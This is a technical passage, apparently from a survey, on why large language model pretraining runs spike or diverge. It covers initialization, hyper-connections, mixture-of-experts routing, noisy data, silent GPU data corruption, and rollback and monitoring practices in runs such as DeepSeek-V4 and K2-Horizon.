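The usual initialization met only the condition on sub-layers. It draws weights with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/(5d)}$, then multiplies the last matrix of each sub-layer by $1/\sqrt{2N}$, where $N$ is the number of layers. The token embeddings, which start the residual path, also get a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/(5d)}$. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, a width of $d = 2{,}304$ and 24 layers, this is 0.013, so the formula gives an amplification of about 40 for the first feed-forward sub-layer. The standard deviation of the embeddings also shrinks as models get wider, which may be one reason larger models are less stable.

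Either of two small changes satisfies the missing condition. Scaled Embed multiplies the embeddings by $\sqrt d$, a step in the original 2017 transformer that later software dropped. This raises their standard deviation to 0.63 and lowers the estimate for that sub-layer to about 1.8. Embed LN normalizes the embeddings instead, which lowers the estimate to about 1.5.

Takase and colleagues trained models with 350 million and 1.7 billion parameters on web text for 35,000 steps. At both sizes, loss and gradients spiked in the standard setup and with Embed Detach, an earlier remedy that shrinks the embeddings' gradients but leaves the embeddings small. They did not spike with Scaled Embed or Embed LN. At 1.7 billion parameters, both methods reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 21.29 on Wikipedia text, compared with 22.58 for the standard setup.

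When the standard 13-billion-parameter model was trained at a learning rate of 0.0003, its loss began to rise around step 10,000, and its gradient soon became too large for training to continue. At the same size and learning rate, the Scaled Embed model trained steadily to a perplexity of 14.47. At a third of that rate, both models were stable and reached similar perplexities of 15.12 and 15.25. Like query-key normalization, Scaled Embed improved results by allowing a higher learning rate.

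Further tests support both conditions. Larger initial weights in the sub-layers brought spikes back even with scaled embeddings. Raising the embeddings' standard deviation to 5 or 50 prevented spikes but produced worse models.

The theory explains early instability better than late failures. Its estimates use the initial weights, which have changed a great deal by step 10,000, and the basic derivation ignores the feed-forward network's activation function. Takase and colleagues recommend combining their conditions with other safeguards, such as z-loss.

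In a 40-layer model, the factor $1/\sqrt{2N}$ also makes some matrices nine times smaller than the rest. AdamW's steps are about the same size for large and small weights, so those matrices change about nine times faster relative to their own size. Nishida, Nishida and Saito (2024), in *Initialization of Large Language Models via Reparameterization to Mitigate Loss Spikes*, tried to remove this side effect with WeSaR, a method that replaces each matrix $W$ with $\alpha W$, where $\alpha$ is a single trainable number. All the matrices $W$ start at the same scale, and $\alpha$ supplies the smaller scale where a layer needs it. WeSaR stabilized training at 130 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters, although the largest runs covered only the first tenth of a normal training run.

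WeSaR kept both small sub-layers and scaled embeddings. Developers of large models in 2026 still try to keep each layer's contribution small relative to the residual path, but they increasingly use gates and clamps to enforce this throughout training instead of relying on the initial weights alone.

### Hyper-connections and the manifold constraint

Some of those developers have also rebuilt the residual path itself. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, replaced the single path with several parallel ones, called streams, and reported significant improvements in language-model pretraining. With $n$ streams, usually four, the hidden state becomes a matrix $X_l$ with one row per stream, and a sub-layer changes it as follows:

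$$X_{l+1}=H_l\,X_l+w_l\,F_l(r_l^\top X_l)$$

The read weights $r_l$ combine the streams into one input for the sub-layer. The write weights $w_l$ distribute its output among the streams, and the $n\times n$ matrix $H_l$ mixes the streams. An ordinary residual path has one stream and $H_l=1$.

The mixing matrices remove the guarantee that the residual path carries a signal unchanged. Suppose two streams hold the values 3 and 1, and each step adds a tenth of each stream to the other. The first step gives 3.1 and 1.3, so the total rises from 4 to 4.4. After 60 steps, the total is about 300 times its original value.

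Engineers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found this kind of growth in a 27-billion-parameter model. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the loss surged around step 12,000 and the gradient norm became unstable. The product of the mixing matrices amplified some signals by up to about 3,000 times.

Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) address this instability by forcing every mixing matrix to be doubly stochastic, meaning its entries are non-negative and each row and column sums to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, and the sum of the streams stays the same. In the two-stream example, a row of 0.9 and 0.1 turns 3 and 1 into 2.8 and 1.2. Multiplying doubly stochastic matrices gives another doubly stochastic matrix, so both properties hold at any depth. To obtain such a matrix, the model exponentiates the entries to make them positive, then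 rescales the columns and rows in turn 20 times. It also keeps the read weights between 0 and 1 and the write weights between 0 and 2.

The constraint cut the largest amplification from about 3,000 to 1.6. The final loss was 0.021 lower than with ordinary residual connections, and training took 6.7% longer. DeepSeek later used mHC in DeepSeek-V4.

Later studies suggest that the mixing may not be worth its risks. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, found that after an early phase the mixing matrices often stay close to the identity matrix, so the streams exchange little information. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, removed the mixing from models with 15 billion parameters but kept the learned read and write weights. The loss without mixing was 1.660, compared to 1.659 with mHC and 1.678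 with ordinary residual connections. Unconstrained mixing gave a slightly lower loss, 1.657, but it can amplify signals without limit.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a stress test on models with 230 billion parameters and 64 layers, at ten times the reference learning rate. With mHC, the loss spiked and the gradient norm reached about 1.9 million, while two versions without mixing remained stable for all 28,000 steps. They found two weaknesses in the mixing. Twenty rounds of rescaling did not always make each row of the mixing matrix sum to 1, and in one recorded case the rows summed to 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The matrix is also computed from the hidden state, so gradients flow through that computation too, and in one spike the gradient along this route was about nine times as large as the one through the matrix itself. They could not tell whether rounding errors contributed. The instability did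 not start in the mixing. In an early-layer event that they captured, an MoE feed-forward sub-layer turned inputs with a typical size of 0.29 into outputs with a typical size of 23,100. The extreme learning rate limits what the test implies for ordinary runs.

### Why experts add a failure of their own

MoE layers are prone to two kinds of trouble, uneven routing and very large activations, and each can make the other worse.

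Uneven routing reinforces itself because busy experts train on more tokens, improve faster and attract still more. Many developers counter this with a bias that the layer adds to each expert's score when it selects experts. Hernanz (2026), in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, writes the update after each step as

$$b_i\leftarrow b_i+u\,\mathrm{sign}\!\Big(\frac1E-\ell_i\Big)$$

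where $\ell_i$ is the share of selections that went to expert $i$, $E$ is the number of experts, and $u$ is usually 0.001. The bias is simple but slow. Suppose every token's score for one expert is 0.2 higher than for another. One bias falls and the other rises by 0.001 per step, so closing the gap takes at least 100 steps, and the favored expert is overloaded in the meantime.

Hernanz saw such overloads in small models with 55 and 108 million active parameters. When Muon trained the body of the network, the busiest expert in the first MoE layer averaged four to seven times its fair share of tokens soon after warmup. The inputs to that router shared a large component, so it tended to send all tokens to the same experts. Subtracting the average input removed the overload but changed the loss by less than 0.003, so uneven routing did little harm in these short runs.

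Larger runs have fared worse, according to the reports Hernanz collected. In NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, one expert in the first MoE layer was handling 4.8 times its fair share of tokens near the start of pretraining. By 12 trillion tokens, the highest load in that layer was about 12 times the fair share. NVIDIA found this imbalance while investigating a later divergence and links it to the instability. In preliminary runs of another open model, Laguna M.1, the experts in the first three MoE layers collapsed one layer after another from about 450 billion tokens onward, until training diverged.

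Developers also disagree about which optimizer should train the router. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 appear to use Muon, whereas Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses AdamW because Muon made the router unstable early in training. Hernanz's experiments favor Muon, since switching only the router to AdamW made expert loads shift more during warmup and slightly raised the loss. However, the models in those experiments had at most one-fiftieth as many active parameters as the three developers' models.

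Large activations come from the design of the experts. Most use SwiGLU, a feed-forward network that computes two projections of its input, a gate $g$ and a linear part $v$, and multiplies them entry by entry before applying a final matrix. If both projections become ten times as large, their product becomes a hundred times as large. This oversized output enters the residual path and changes the inputs of all later routers. The routers may then send tokens to experts that were rarely trained on similar ones, and those experts can produce further outliers and unusual gradients. Other methods address the experts' updates. EnergyCal, for example, shrinks weak Muon updates.

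### How DeepSeek-V4 handled its spikes

*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of this combination in a very large model. The larger of its two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. Each of its 61 layers has 384 routed experts and sends each token to six of them. In the first three layers, a fixed function of the token's identity picks the experts, so disturbed activations cannot change the choice. DeepSeek trained the model on 33 trillion tokens, mostly with Muon.

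Training was notably unstable for both models. Rolling back stabilized it temporarily, but the loss spiked again because the cause remained. The engineers consistently found outliers in the MoE layers when the loss spiked, and routing seemed to make these outliers worse. They used one technique to interrupt the loop between routing and outliers, and another to limit the outliers directly.

Anticipatory Routing separates the choice of experts from the latest weight updates. It works as follows:

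1. When the loss spikes, an automatic detector triggers a short rollback and turns on Anticipatory Routing.
2. At step $t-\Delta t$, the system loads the batch meant for step $t$, runs it forward through the current weights $\theta_{t-\Delta t}$, and stores the experts chosen for each token.
3. At step $t$, the model processes that batch with its newer weights $\theta_t$, but sends each token to the stored experts.
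4. After a certain period, the run returns to ordinary routing.

In ordinary training, a bad update changes the routes at the next step, and the new routes shape the following update. With stored routes, the most recent updates cannot affect which experts a token reaches, which gives the rest of the network time to settle. Fetching the batch early also avoids keeping two copies of the weights loaded.

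The extra forward pass makes training about 20% slower while the method is on. If it were active for 5% of a run, the run would take about 1% longer, plus the time lost to rollbacks. DeepSeek describes the total overhead as negligible and reports no loss of model quality.

SwiGLU clamping applies to every step. It limits the linear part to the range from −10 to 10 and caps the gate at 10:

$$F(x)=W_2\big(\min(g,10)\odot\mathrm{clip}(v,-10,10)\big)$$

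The gate function barely goes below zero, so with the clamp no product can exceed 100 in magnitude. Without it, a gate of 300 and a linear part of 200 would give 60,000. Values within the limits pass through unchanged, which probably explains why the clamp did not hurt the model. The clamp should make outputs like the 23,100 that Zhang and colleagues recorded much rarer, and they suggest this as a possible reason for DeepSeek's choice.

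Evidence for the two techniques comes from the production runs. DeepSeek describes them as effective but does not report the length of the delay $\Delta t$, the number of spikes, or any comparison run with only one of the two. It also acknowledges that "a comprehensive theoretical understanding of their underlying mechanisms remains an open question". Other teams therefore have good reason to try both, but cannot tell in advance which one their model needs.

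Some large MoE models train stably without QK-Clip or SwiGLU clamping. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a model with 125 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, and four residual streams. The design omits the mixing matrices and passes what each sub-layer reads through a gate that scales every entry separately. At four times the best learning rate, the previous architecture spiked often and the new one remained stable. The gate was a main reason, according to a test that changed nothing else. The full run had no loss spikes or abnormal gradient norms. The gate has not yet been tested at the scale of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has eight times as many active parameters.

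## What sets off a spike: data, hardware faults and chance

Oversized activations, long keys and drifting output scores build up over thousands of steps, leaving the weights and optimizer in a state where a disturbance can grow instead of fading. The loss then jumps at one particular step, triggered by something unusual such as a strange batch of text or a wrong number from a faulty chip. Removing one trigger does little good if the next ordinary batch can do the same damage.

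### Replaying and skipping the data

In 2022, Google's PaLM team tested whether particular batches of data cause loss spikes. The engineers reran the same batches from different checkpoints, and the spikes did not return, according to Chen and colleagues' study of output-layer rounding. The batches alone were therefore not enough to cause a spike, but a spike may still require both a certain batch and a certain state of the model.

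Chen and colleagues then examined individual tokens in a 162-million-parameter model. They trained it at a learning rate of 0.15, without learned gains in its normalization layers, which made fast spikes common. During a spike, a small share of tokens had losses above 100 nats and accounted for most of the jump. Because a batch's loss is the average over its tokens, 0.2% of tokens with a loss of 100 nats each are enough to raise it by 0.2.

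The researchers then tried ignoring such tokens. They compared each token's loss with the losses from the previous 256 steps and masked the extreme outliers. Masking as little as 0.2% of tokens removed the major spikes, but the model learned more slowly. Some of the masked tokens were probably rare but useful text, because a model also has a high loss on text it has yet to learn.

At the peak of one spike, a single ordinary word caused the model's worst prediction. The text ended with "The Command", and the next token was "ery", completing "Commandery". The model gave its highest score, 782, to the unrelated fragment "ible", and the loss on that token was 610 nats. When the researchers replaced "Command" with a comma and kept the same target, the loss fell to 12.7 nats. The standard deviation of the scores fell from 122 to 7, a typical value for normal steps. The original phrase is ordinary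 English, so a filter for bad data would be unlikely to remove it.

Skipping whole batches did not work either. Chen and colleagues discarded every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from its recent average and rolled the optimizer back one or two steps. The spikes soon returned, along with sharp swings in the average output score, which drifts under AdamW. In the same study, learned gains suppressed fast spikes without any change to the data. The study's learning rate was about 1,000 times that of the K2-Horizon flagship, so a production model may be less fragile and may benefit more from skipping a truly abnormal batch.

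### Random tokens in the training text

Web text contains strings that no model can predict, such as the random digits and letters of hash codes. Many developers suspect that this noise destabilizes training. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding random tokens to clean text from the data mixture for Meta's Llama 4.

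Their models had 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters and did not use query-key normalization. Each run lasted 20,000 steps of about 260,000 tokens each. The researchers ran every setting with 20 seeds and counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats above its lowest value so far for at least 600 steps in a row. That rule excludes fast spikes. None of the 20 runs on clean text diverged at any model size.

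They added noise in two ways. Overwriting replaces each token with a random one with probability $\alpha$. Insertion keeps the original $n$ tokens and adds

$$\frac{n\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

random tokens at random positions, so a 900-token document with 10% noise gains 100 tokens. Insertion caused more divergence than overwriting.

The number of different noise tokens mattered most in the first experiments, which used 540-million-parameter models and 55% noise. The researchers drew the noise from sets of between five tokens and the full vocabulary of 200,000, and smaller sets caused divergence more often. The choice of tokens hardly mattered, since sets of five common tokens and sets of five tokens that never appear in the clean text gave similar results. An earlier study by Ru and colleagues had found that noise did little harm, but it drew noise from the full vocabulary, which Zhang and colleagues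 found destabilizes training much less. Real noise often contains few different tokens. A hash code, for example, uses only digits and a few letters.

The remaining experiments inserted tokens from a set of five. Larger models diverged more often, and depth explained most of the difference. Widening a 10-layer model from 542 million to 3.4 billion parameters had a limited effect. Deepening a model from 5 to 35 layers made it far less stable, even though it grew only from 1.1 to 2.5 billion parameters. The 35-layer model diverged in 15% of runs at 5% noise.

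That figure comes from three runs out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Even 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. The steady rise in divergence with noise and depth is better evidence than any single percentage.

The researchers did not find mixture-of-experts models more exposed to noise than ordinary models with the same number of active parameters, even though a router could send most of the noise to a few experts. In the models they tested, which had 16 experts, the share of noise an expert received was unrelated to the size of its outputs (average correlation −0.009).

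Zhang and colleagues also looked for a way to tell noise apart from an excessive learning rate. They trained 540-million-parameter models on clean text at learning rates from 0.0325 to 0.0525, and on noisy text at the usual 0.0185, with noise levels chosen to give similar divergence rates. At step 1,000 they recorded the largest attention logit:

| | Noisy text | High learning rate |
|---|---|---|
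| Largest logit above which some seeds diverged | about 1,800 | about 4,000 |
| Size of the weights | smaller, and no larger with more noise | larger, and growing with the learning rate |

The noisy runs' logits stayed below 4,000, even where all of those runs diverged. If a diverging run's largest logit is between the two thresholds, the run therefore probably has a data problem. Both thresholds held for other model sizes and for a mixture-of-experts model.

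The numbers do not transfer to other training recipes, however. Wortsman and colleagues had found a threshold of 10,000 for high learning rates, measured at step 2,000 with a longer warmup. Developers would need to find their own thresholds by making small models fail on purpose. Even then, a threshold applies to a training configuration rather than to each run, because some seeds exceeded it and remained stable.

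Experiments with query-key normalization most clearly separate the trigger of instability from a model's vulnerability to it. At 70% noise, all 20 runs without the normalization diverged, and none with it did. Cleaning the data was still the better remedy, because noise raised the loss on clean tokens even in stable runs.

Two features of the study limit what it implies for large runs. The researchers scattered noise through every document, whereas real hash codes cluster in particular files. They also used a learning rate fairly close to the limit, since clean runs began to fail somewhere between 1.8 and 2.8 times that rate. Noise may do less harm to a run further below its limit, although production models have many more layers than these.

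### Chance

Runs with the same settings can turn out very differently because of the random seed alone. Zhang and colleagues trained four copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on text with 15% noise, changing only the seed. Two diverged, one had loss spikes but recovered, and one trained smoothly. Chen and colleagues also show two runs that differed only in their seed, one with fast spikes and one without. A single successful pilot run is therefore weak evidence that a recipe is safe.

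Fixing the seed does not remove chance entirely, because computers round after every addition, which makes the result depend on the order of the additions. In FP32, adding 100,000,000 and −100,000,000 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −100,000,000 and 1 first gives −100,000,000 after rounding, and adding 100,000,000 to that gives 0. Thousands of processors add up their gradients at every step, and the order can change when a network link fails.

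*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured such effects at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The same training configuration gave visibly different losses on different network layouts. Moving a job from 128 to 64 GPUs changed the loss by more than a defective GPU did. Engineers who rerun a failed job on a smaller cluster may therefore be unable to tell a fault from ordinary variation.

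ByteDance used deterministic training, in which the software fixes the order of every operation and reproduces the same random choices, so two healthy runs from the same checkpoint match bit for bit. This changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%.

### Chips that return wrong numbers

*TrainSDC* (2026) defines silent data corruption as a wrong result that a hardware fault produces without any error signal. The size of the error depends on which bits are wrong. In the FP32 number 1.0, flipping the last bit gives 1.0000001, flipping the lowest exponent bit gives 0.5, and flipping the highest exponent bit gives infinity.

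Faults are rare on any one chip but common in a large cluster. In *Gemini* (2023), a report on its first Gemini models, Google expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two. Zheng and colleagues cite Meta's figures for a cluster of 16,000 GPUs, where hardware failed about every 2.78 hours and roughly 1.4% of the failures were silent corruption. That works out to about one case every eight days.

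The most recent figures from a production cluster also come from ByteDance. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks selected calculations during training and slows training by 0.86%. Over 35 million GPU-hours it found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or about one every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. Only three caused a visible failure, such as an undefined loss, which is about one every seven weeks on such a cluster. Counts made without such a monitor may therefore be far too low. Thirteen incidents came in the first half of the period and five in the second, as ByteDance removed the faulty GPUs.

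Some corruption does produce a spike. In a ByteDance job on about 10,000 GPUs, the loss and the gradient norm jumped, then returned to normal after engineers removed one GPU and resumed. Zheng and colleagues describe a case that took longer to diagnose, with ten runs from one checkpoint on the same cluster. The first two runs spiked, the next two did not, and four later runs spiked at different steps. A software bug would usually cause a failure at the same point each time, so the engineers began to suspect hardware.

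Spikes that occur at different steps each time a run is repeated may come from a faulty chip, or from a vulnerable model whose rounding differs slightly between runs. ByteDance therefore tests the GPUs directly. Its system splits the cluster into two halves, runs the same batch on both and compares the results, which should be identical. A mismatch identifies the faulty part of the cluster, so training can resume within an hour while engineers search for the exact device.

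Google uses a similar check. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the system immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared the results chip by chip. It repeated about 0.25% of all steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed hardware corruption, which is about one in 6,700 of all steps. Google identified faulty chips within minutes, compared with many hours in earlier large runs.

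Testing chips beforehand catches only some of the faults. Zheng and colleagues found that standard tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs, and in Lei and colleagues' smaller sample the manufacturer's tests found two of eight faulty machines. Several features of the faults explain this:

- **Age:** only a quarter of the cases that Zheng and colleagues tracked appeared before the GPUs entered service, and 40% appeared after about a year.
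- **Data:** some GPUs gave wrong answers only for certain operations or ranges of numbers.
- **Irregularity:** Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on one faulty GPU, and the loss went wrong once. Repeating one faulty multiplication gave three different wrong answers: a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, and infinity.

Memory protection can also fail. In one of Lei and colleagues' cases, a single bit of a stored number flipped between the forward and backward passes without triggering the GPU's error correction.

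Such errors are hard to detect from the loss. Zheng and colleagues changed 10% of the values in a run's tensors by 1% or 10%, and the loss moved by less than 5% at first. The difference became harder to see as training continued. *TrainSDC* also found that the largest immediate error is not always the most harmful, because some errors fade and others bias later updates. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) simulated permanently faulty GPUs in small language models. In some runs no undefined number appeared, but the loss settled above its normal level. Without a healthy run for comparison, engineers would have no obvious reason to suspect a fault.

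Injected faults can also look like other kinds of instability. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) injected faults that caused short spikes in loss, gradient norm and attention logits, as well as lasting changes in the weights. In models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, recomputing the latest step after detecting a suspicious update limited the damage. This works for a one-time error but would fail if the same chip kept making the error.

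The harm a hardware fault does also depends on how stable the run already was. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* (2025), by researchers at Amazon, reports that corruption did more damage when training was more unstable. Measures that make training more stable may therefore also limit the harm from faults that no test has caught.

### A change in the data that looked like instability

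Sometimes the loss jumps even though nothing is wrong with the model. Marin saw this late in training its 32-billion-parameter model. Near step 190,000, the training loss moved to a new level and stayed there, but the loss on validation text, which the model does not train on, held steady. Damage to the weights would normally have worsened both. The pattern looked like a change in the data mixture, but the team had not changed it.

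The team traced the shift to the way it shuffled documents. To avoid storing a huge list, the software computed the position of each document with the formula

$$p(x)=(ax+b)\bmod N$$

where $N$ is the number of documents and $a$ shares no factor with $N$. This visits every document exactly once. With ten documents, $a=3$ and $b=0$, the order is 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7. With ten million documents and the same $a$, training would sweep through the dataset from start to finish three times. If similar documents sit next to each other in storage, they also arrive together in training, and the loss shifts whenever the sweep reaches easier or harder text.

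Marin replaced the formula with a Feistel permutation, which splits the bits of each position into two halves and mixes them over several rounds. It then went back to step 160,000 and retrained the last 32,000 steps, partly because test questions from a math benchmark had also leaked into the data. The shift did not recur, and every validation loss improved. The second run also used different math data, so the better shuffle may not account for all of the improvement.

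## Detecting a spike, rolling back and changing a run midway

Marin's engineers rolled the run back 32,000 steps because they compared two loss curves and concluded that the data was at fault. Most decisions during a large run are smaller, and many are automated. A monitoring program restarts the run when the loss stays too high, and engineers step in when restarting does not help. *K2-Horizon* describes this process in unusual detail and reports how often the runs were rolled back.

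### Monitoring the loss

The K2 Team ran its training jobs through a program with commands to launch a run, stop it cleanly, or relaunch it from the most recent valid checkpoint. Hardware fails so often on a large cluster that the software restarts runs automatically. The team reserves the word "intervention" for a deliberate human change to a run's configuration, data or code.

*TrainMover* (Lao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a routine restart took an average of 6.47 minutes for a production job on 8,192 GPUs. Stopping the job and assigning replacement machines took about two minutes, and reloading the checkpoint and restarting the software took the remaining 4.45. The paper's system prepares a replacement machine in the background while training continues, which cut the pause to about 20 seconds on 1,024 GPUs. This helps when a machine has failed, but if the model itself is unstable,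 the restarted run may fail again.

For spikes, the K2 Team used a separate monitor. Every 30 minutes it read the last 35 minutes of per-step loss, so consecutive checks overlapped and a short spike at the boundary still appeared whole. It applied two tests to that record:

| Test | Consecutive steps | Every loss above | Largest loss above | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 5 | 0.95 | 0.99 | Notify the engineers |
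| Restart | 10 | 0.97 | 1.2 | Resume from the last checkpoint at or before the first flagged step |

The flagship's one-step spike from an ordinary loss of 0.89 to 1.07 triggers neither test, while the wide spike at step 84,114, which kept the loss above 2 for 151 steps, triggers both. Half of the spike episodes on the accepted trajectory in phase 1 lasted four steps or fewer, which is too short to trigger either test once the ordinary loss is below 0.95. The monitor therefore does not respond to most fast spikes.

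A spike can run for up to half an hour before the monitor detects it. The thresholds are also absolute loss values, so engineers have to reset them whenever the normal loss changes. The flagship's loss averaged 1.10 over the first 100 steps of phase 2, so nearly every healthy step would have exceeded the 0.97 threshold, and only the 1.2 limit could have distinguished a spike.

The monitor also tracks only the training loss. During a later training stage, the 3.7B model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell by about 28 points at one checkpoint and recovered by the next. The loss did not spike, so a loss monitor would not have detected the drop.

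### Spikes and rollbacks in six models

The K2 Team applied the same robust z-score spike detector to the complete history of every pretraining run. The counts below are listed separately for the accepted trajectory and the erased branches.

| Model | Steps | Spikes, accepted trajectory | Spikes, erased branches | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
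| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 3.9 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 1.2 |
| 36B-A4B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 13.8 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 4.6 |

In phase 1 of the flagship's run, 69% of the spike episodes happened on branches that the team later discarded. The raw count of 184 overstates the number of separate problems, because a spike is counted again each time it recurs when the run replays the same steps. Over both phases, 35 of the 40 rollbacks followed a spike episode, and the deepest went back 4,217 steps.

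Model size was a poor predictor of instability. The 7B and 32B models trained on the same batch at every step, yet the 7B model had four times as many spikes on its accepted trajectory and three times as many rollbacks. The 7B model's peak learning rate was twice as high, which may explain part of the gap. The 3.7B and 36B-A4B models are a closer comparison because they shared both their batches and their peak learning rate of 0.0004. The 3.7B model had 225 spikes, while the 36B-A4B model, a mixture-of-experts design with a gate on its attention outputs, had 30. Each model trained only once, so chance may account for some of these differences.

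Spike counts are also a poor guide to how often engineers had to roll back. The 3.7B model had more than twice as many accepted spikes as the 32B model but only one rollback, compared with 13. Most of the 3.7B model's spikes evidently faded before anyone needed to act.

The timing of the spikes fits the team's suspicion about constant learning rates. In the 0.9B run, whose learning rate decayed throughout, 91% of the episodes started in the first 40% of training. In the other runs, which stayed at their peak rate, the share was between 43% and 67%.

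Phase 2 of the flagship's run was more stable than phase 1, but the cause is unclear because the team made three changes between the phases. It changed the data mixture, discarded the optimizer's state and warmed the learning rate up again over 1,000 steps.

After pretraining, the flagship trained for another 57,000 steps on longer documents, mostly at a lower learning rate. The K2 Team describes this stage as far milder, and ten of its twelve accepted spikes were barely above the detection threshold. But the run still needed three rollbacks, about five per 100,000 steps, which is close to the rate in phase 2. The clearer improvement was that the rollbacks were shorter, with none going back more than 1,249 steps.

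### A checkpoint that kept failing

Near step 199,555 of phase 1, the flagship's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Uniform guessing would have given 12.4, so the model was confidently wrong. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500 and failed again in nearly the same place. Of ten attempts, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. In one of the five, the loss passed 9 at step 199,540.

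Engineers then rolled back much further, to step 196,000. The new run did not spike at the same point, and neither did four later restarts from its checkpoint at step 199,500. The old checkpoint at step 199,500 was probably already damaged, even though the loss still looked normal. The PaLM team's replays from different checkpoints had suggested the same thing.

The repair did not last. Spikes appeared near steps 199,860 and 199,900, and again near step 200,520. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times. At 6.47 minutes per restart, forty attempts would take over four hours, not counting the repeated steps. Training got past this stretch only after a rollback to step 200,000.

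The K2 Team deliberately gave the monitor no rule against resuming from the same checkpoint again and again, so that repeated failures at one step would draw an engineer's attention to the checkpoint. The engineer then decided how far to go back. Going back 500 steps was enough near step 200,520, but the first failure had needed a rollback of 3,500 steps.

A replay can also fail because it repeats the failed attempt too closely. DeepSeek-V4's automatic response avoided this by switching to Anticipatory Routing after each short rollback.

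### Looking for an earlier warning

Engineers would lose less work if they could predict spikes. The K2 Team looked for warning signs in the gradient norm, which most developers already record. The team modeled the chance that a spike begins at a given step, accounting for the time since the last spike or restart and the number of recent spikes.

A clear signal appeared only in the last ten steps before a spike. For each standard deviation that the logarithm of the gradient norm rose in those steps, the odds of a spike nearly doubled (a factor of 1.9 in the first phase and 1.8 in the second). Rises between 11 and 100 steps before a spike did not measurably improve the prediction. The rise in the last ten steps may already be part of the spike.

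Even inside the ten-step window, the signal would make a poor alarm because spikes are rare, with about one episode per 2,500 steps in the accepted trajectory of phase 1. A norm two standard deviations above normal would raise the chance of a spike at any one step to about one in 700, so nearly all the alarms would be false. The norm also exceeded the clipping limit on about 1.5% of the steps in phase 1, far more often than spikes began.

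Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) take a narrower approach in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*. They start from a fault they understand, predict where in the model it will leave a lasting trace, and monitor that place. Their main example is a rounding fault in the backward pass of FlashAttention, related to the one that caused delayed divergence in the 450-million-parameter model.

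The fault has a bias, so it pushes the query and key weights in much the same direction at every step. Ten thousand biased errors of equal size add up to 10,000 units, whereas 10,000 random ones add up to only about 100. Recent changes to the weights should therefore concentrate in a few directions. To measure this, Huang and colleagues subtract the weights of 500 steps earlier from the current ones and compute the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the difference. They then calculate an effective number of directions:

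$$S=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}$$

Four equally strong directions give $S=4$. If one of them holds 97% of the total and the others 1% each, $S$ falls to about 1.2.

Attention logits depend on the product of the query and key matrices, so the signal is clearer in the change to that product, which is approximately

$$\Delta F\approx\Delta W_q W_k^\top+W_q\,\Delta W_k^\top$$

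where $\Delta W_q$ and $\Delta W_k$ are the changes over the 500 steps. The calculation needs only saved weights, so developers don't have to modify the attention software or slow it down.

Huang and colleagues tested the monitor on a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active. They deliberately made the fault worse by keeping only two, one or none of BF16's usual seven fraction bits in two numbers that the backward pass uses.

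With no digits left, the loss began to rise near step 19,000. At step 15,000, the loss and gradient norm were still falling and the model's score on a common-sense test was still improving, but $S$ was already about 13% lower than in a healthy run. That drop was a warning roughly 4,000 steps ahead of the rise. When computed on the weights themselves instead of their recent changes, $S$ was only 3% lower.

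With one digit, the loss rose near step 36,000. At step 35,000, the product-based $S$ was 26% below its value in the healthy run, while $S$ calculated from the separate query and key updates was 17% below. The mildest fault left a gap of 10%, but the researchers report a rise in loss only for the two harsher faults, so a gap alone does not show that a run is about to fail.

The same study proposes a monitor for routers in mixture-of-experts models. It tracks the entropy of the router's probabilities for each token, which measures how evenly they are spread over the experts. With 128 experts, the entropy is 4.85 if all are equally likely and zero if one has all the probability. Another common monitor measures how similar the experts' router weights are. This can mislead, because adding the same vector to every expert's weights raises the similarity without changing the routing. In two healthy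 models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the similarity is 0 and 0.51 respectively, but the entropy is about 94% of the maximum in both.

The two monitors responded to different faults. When the attention fault had lowered the attention measure by 13%, the router's entropy was within 0.6% of its healthy value. Engineers could use such differences to find which part of a model is failing.

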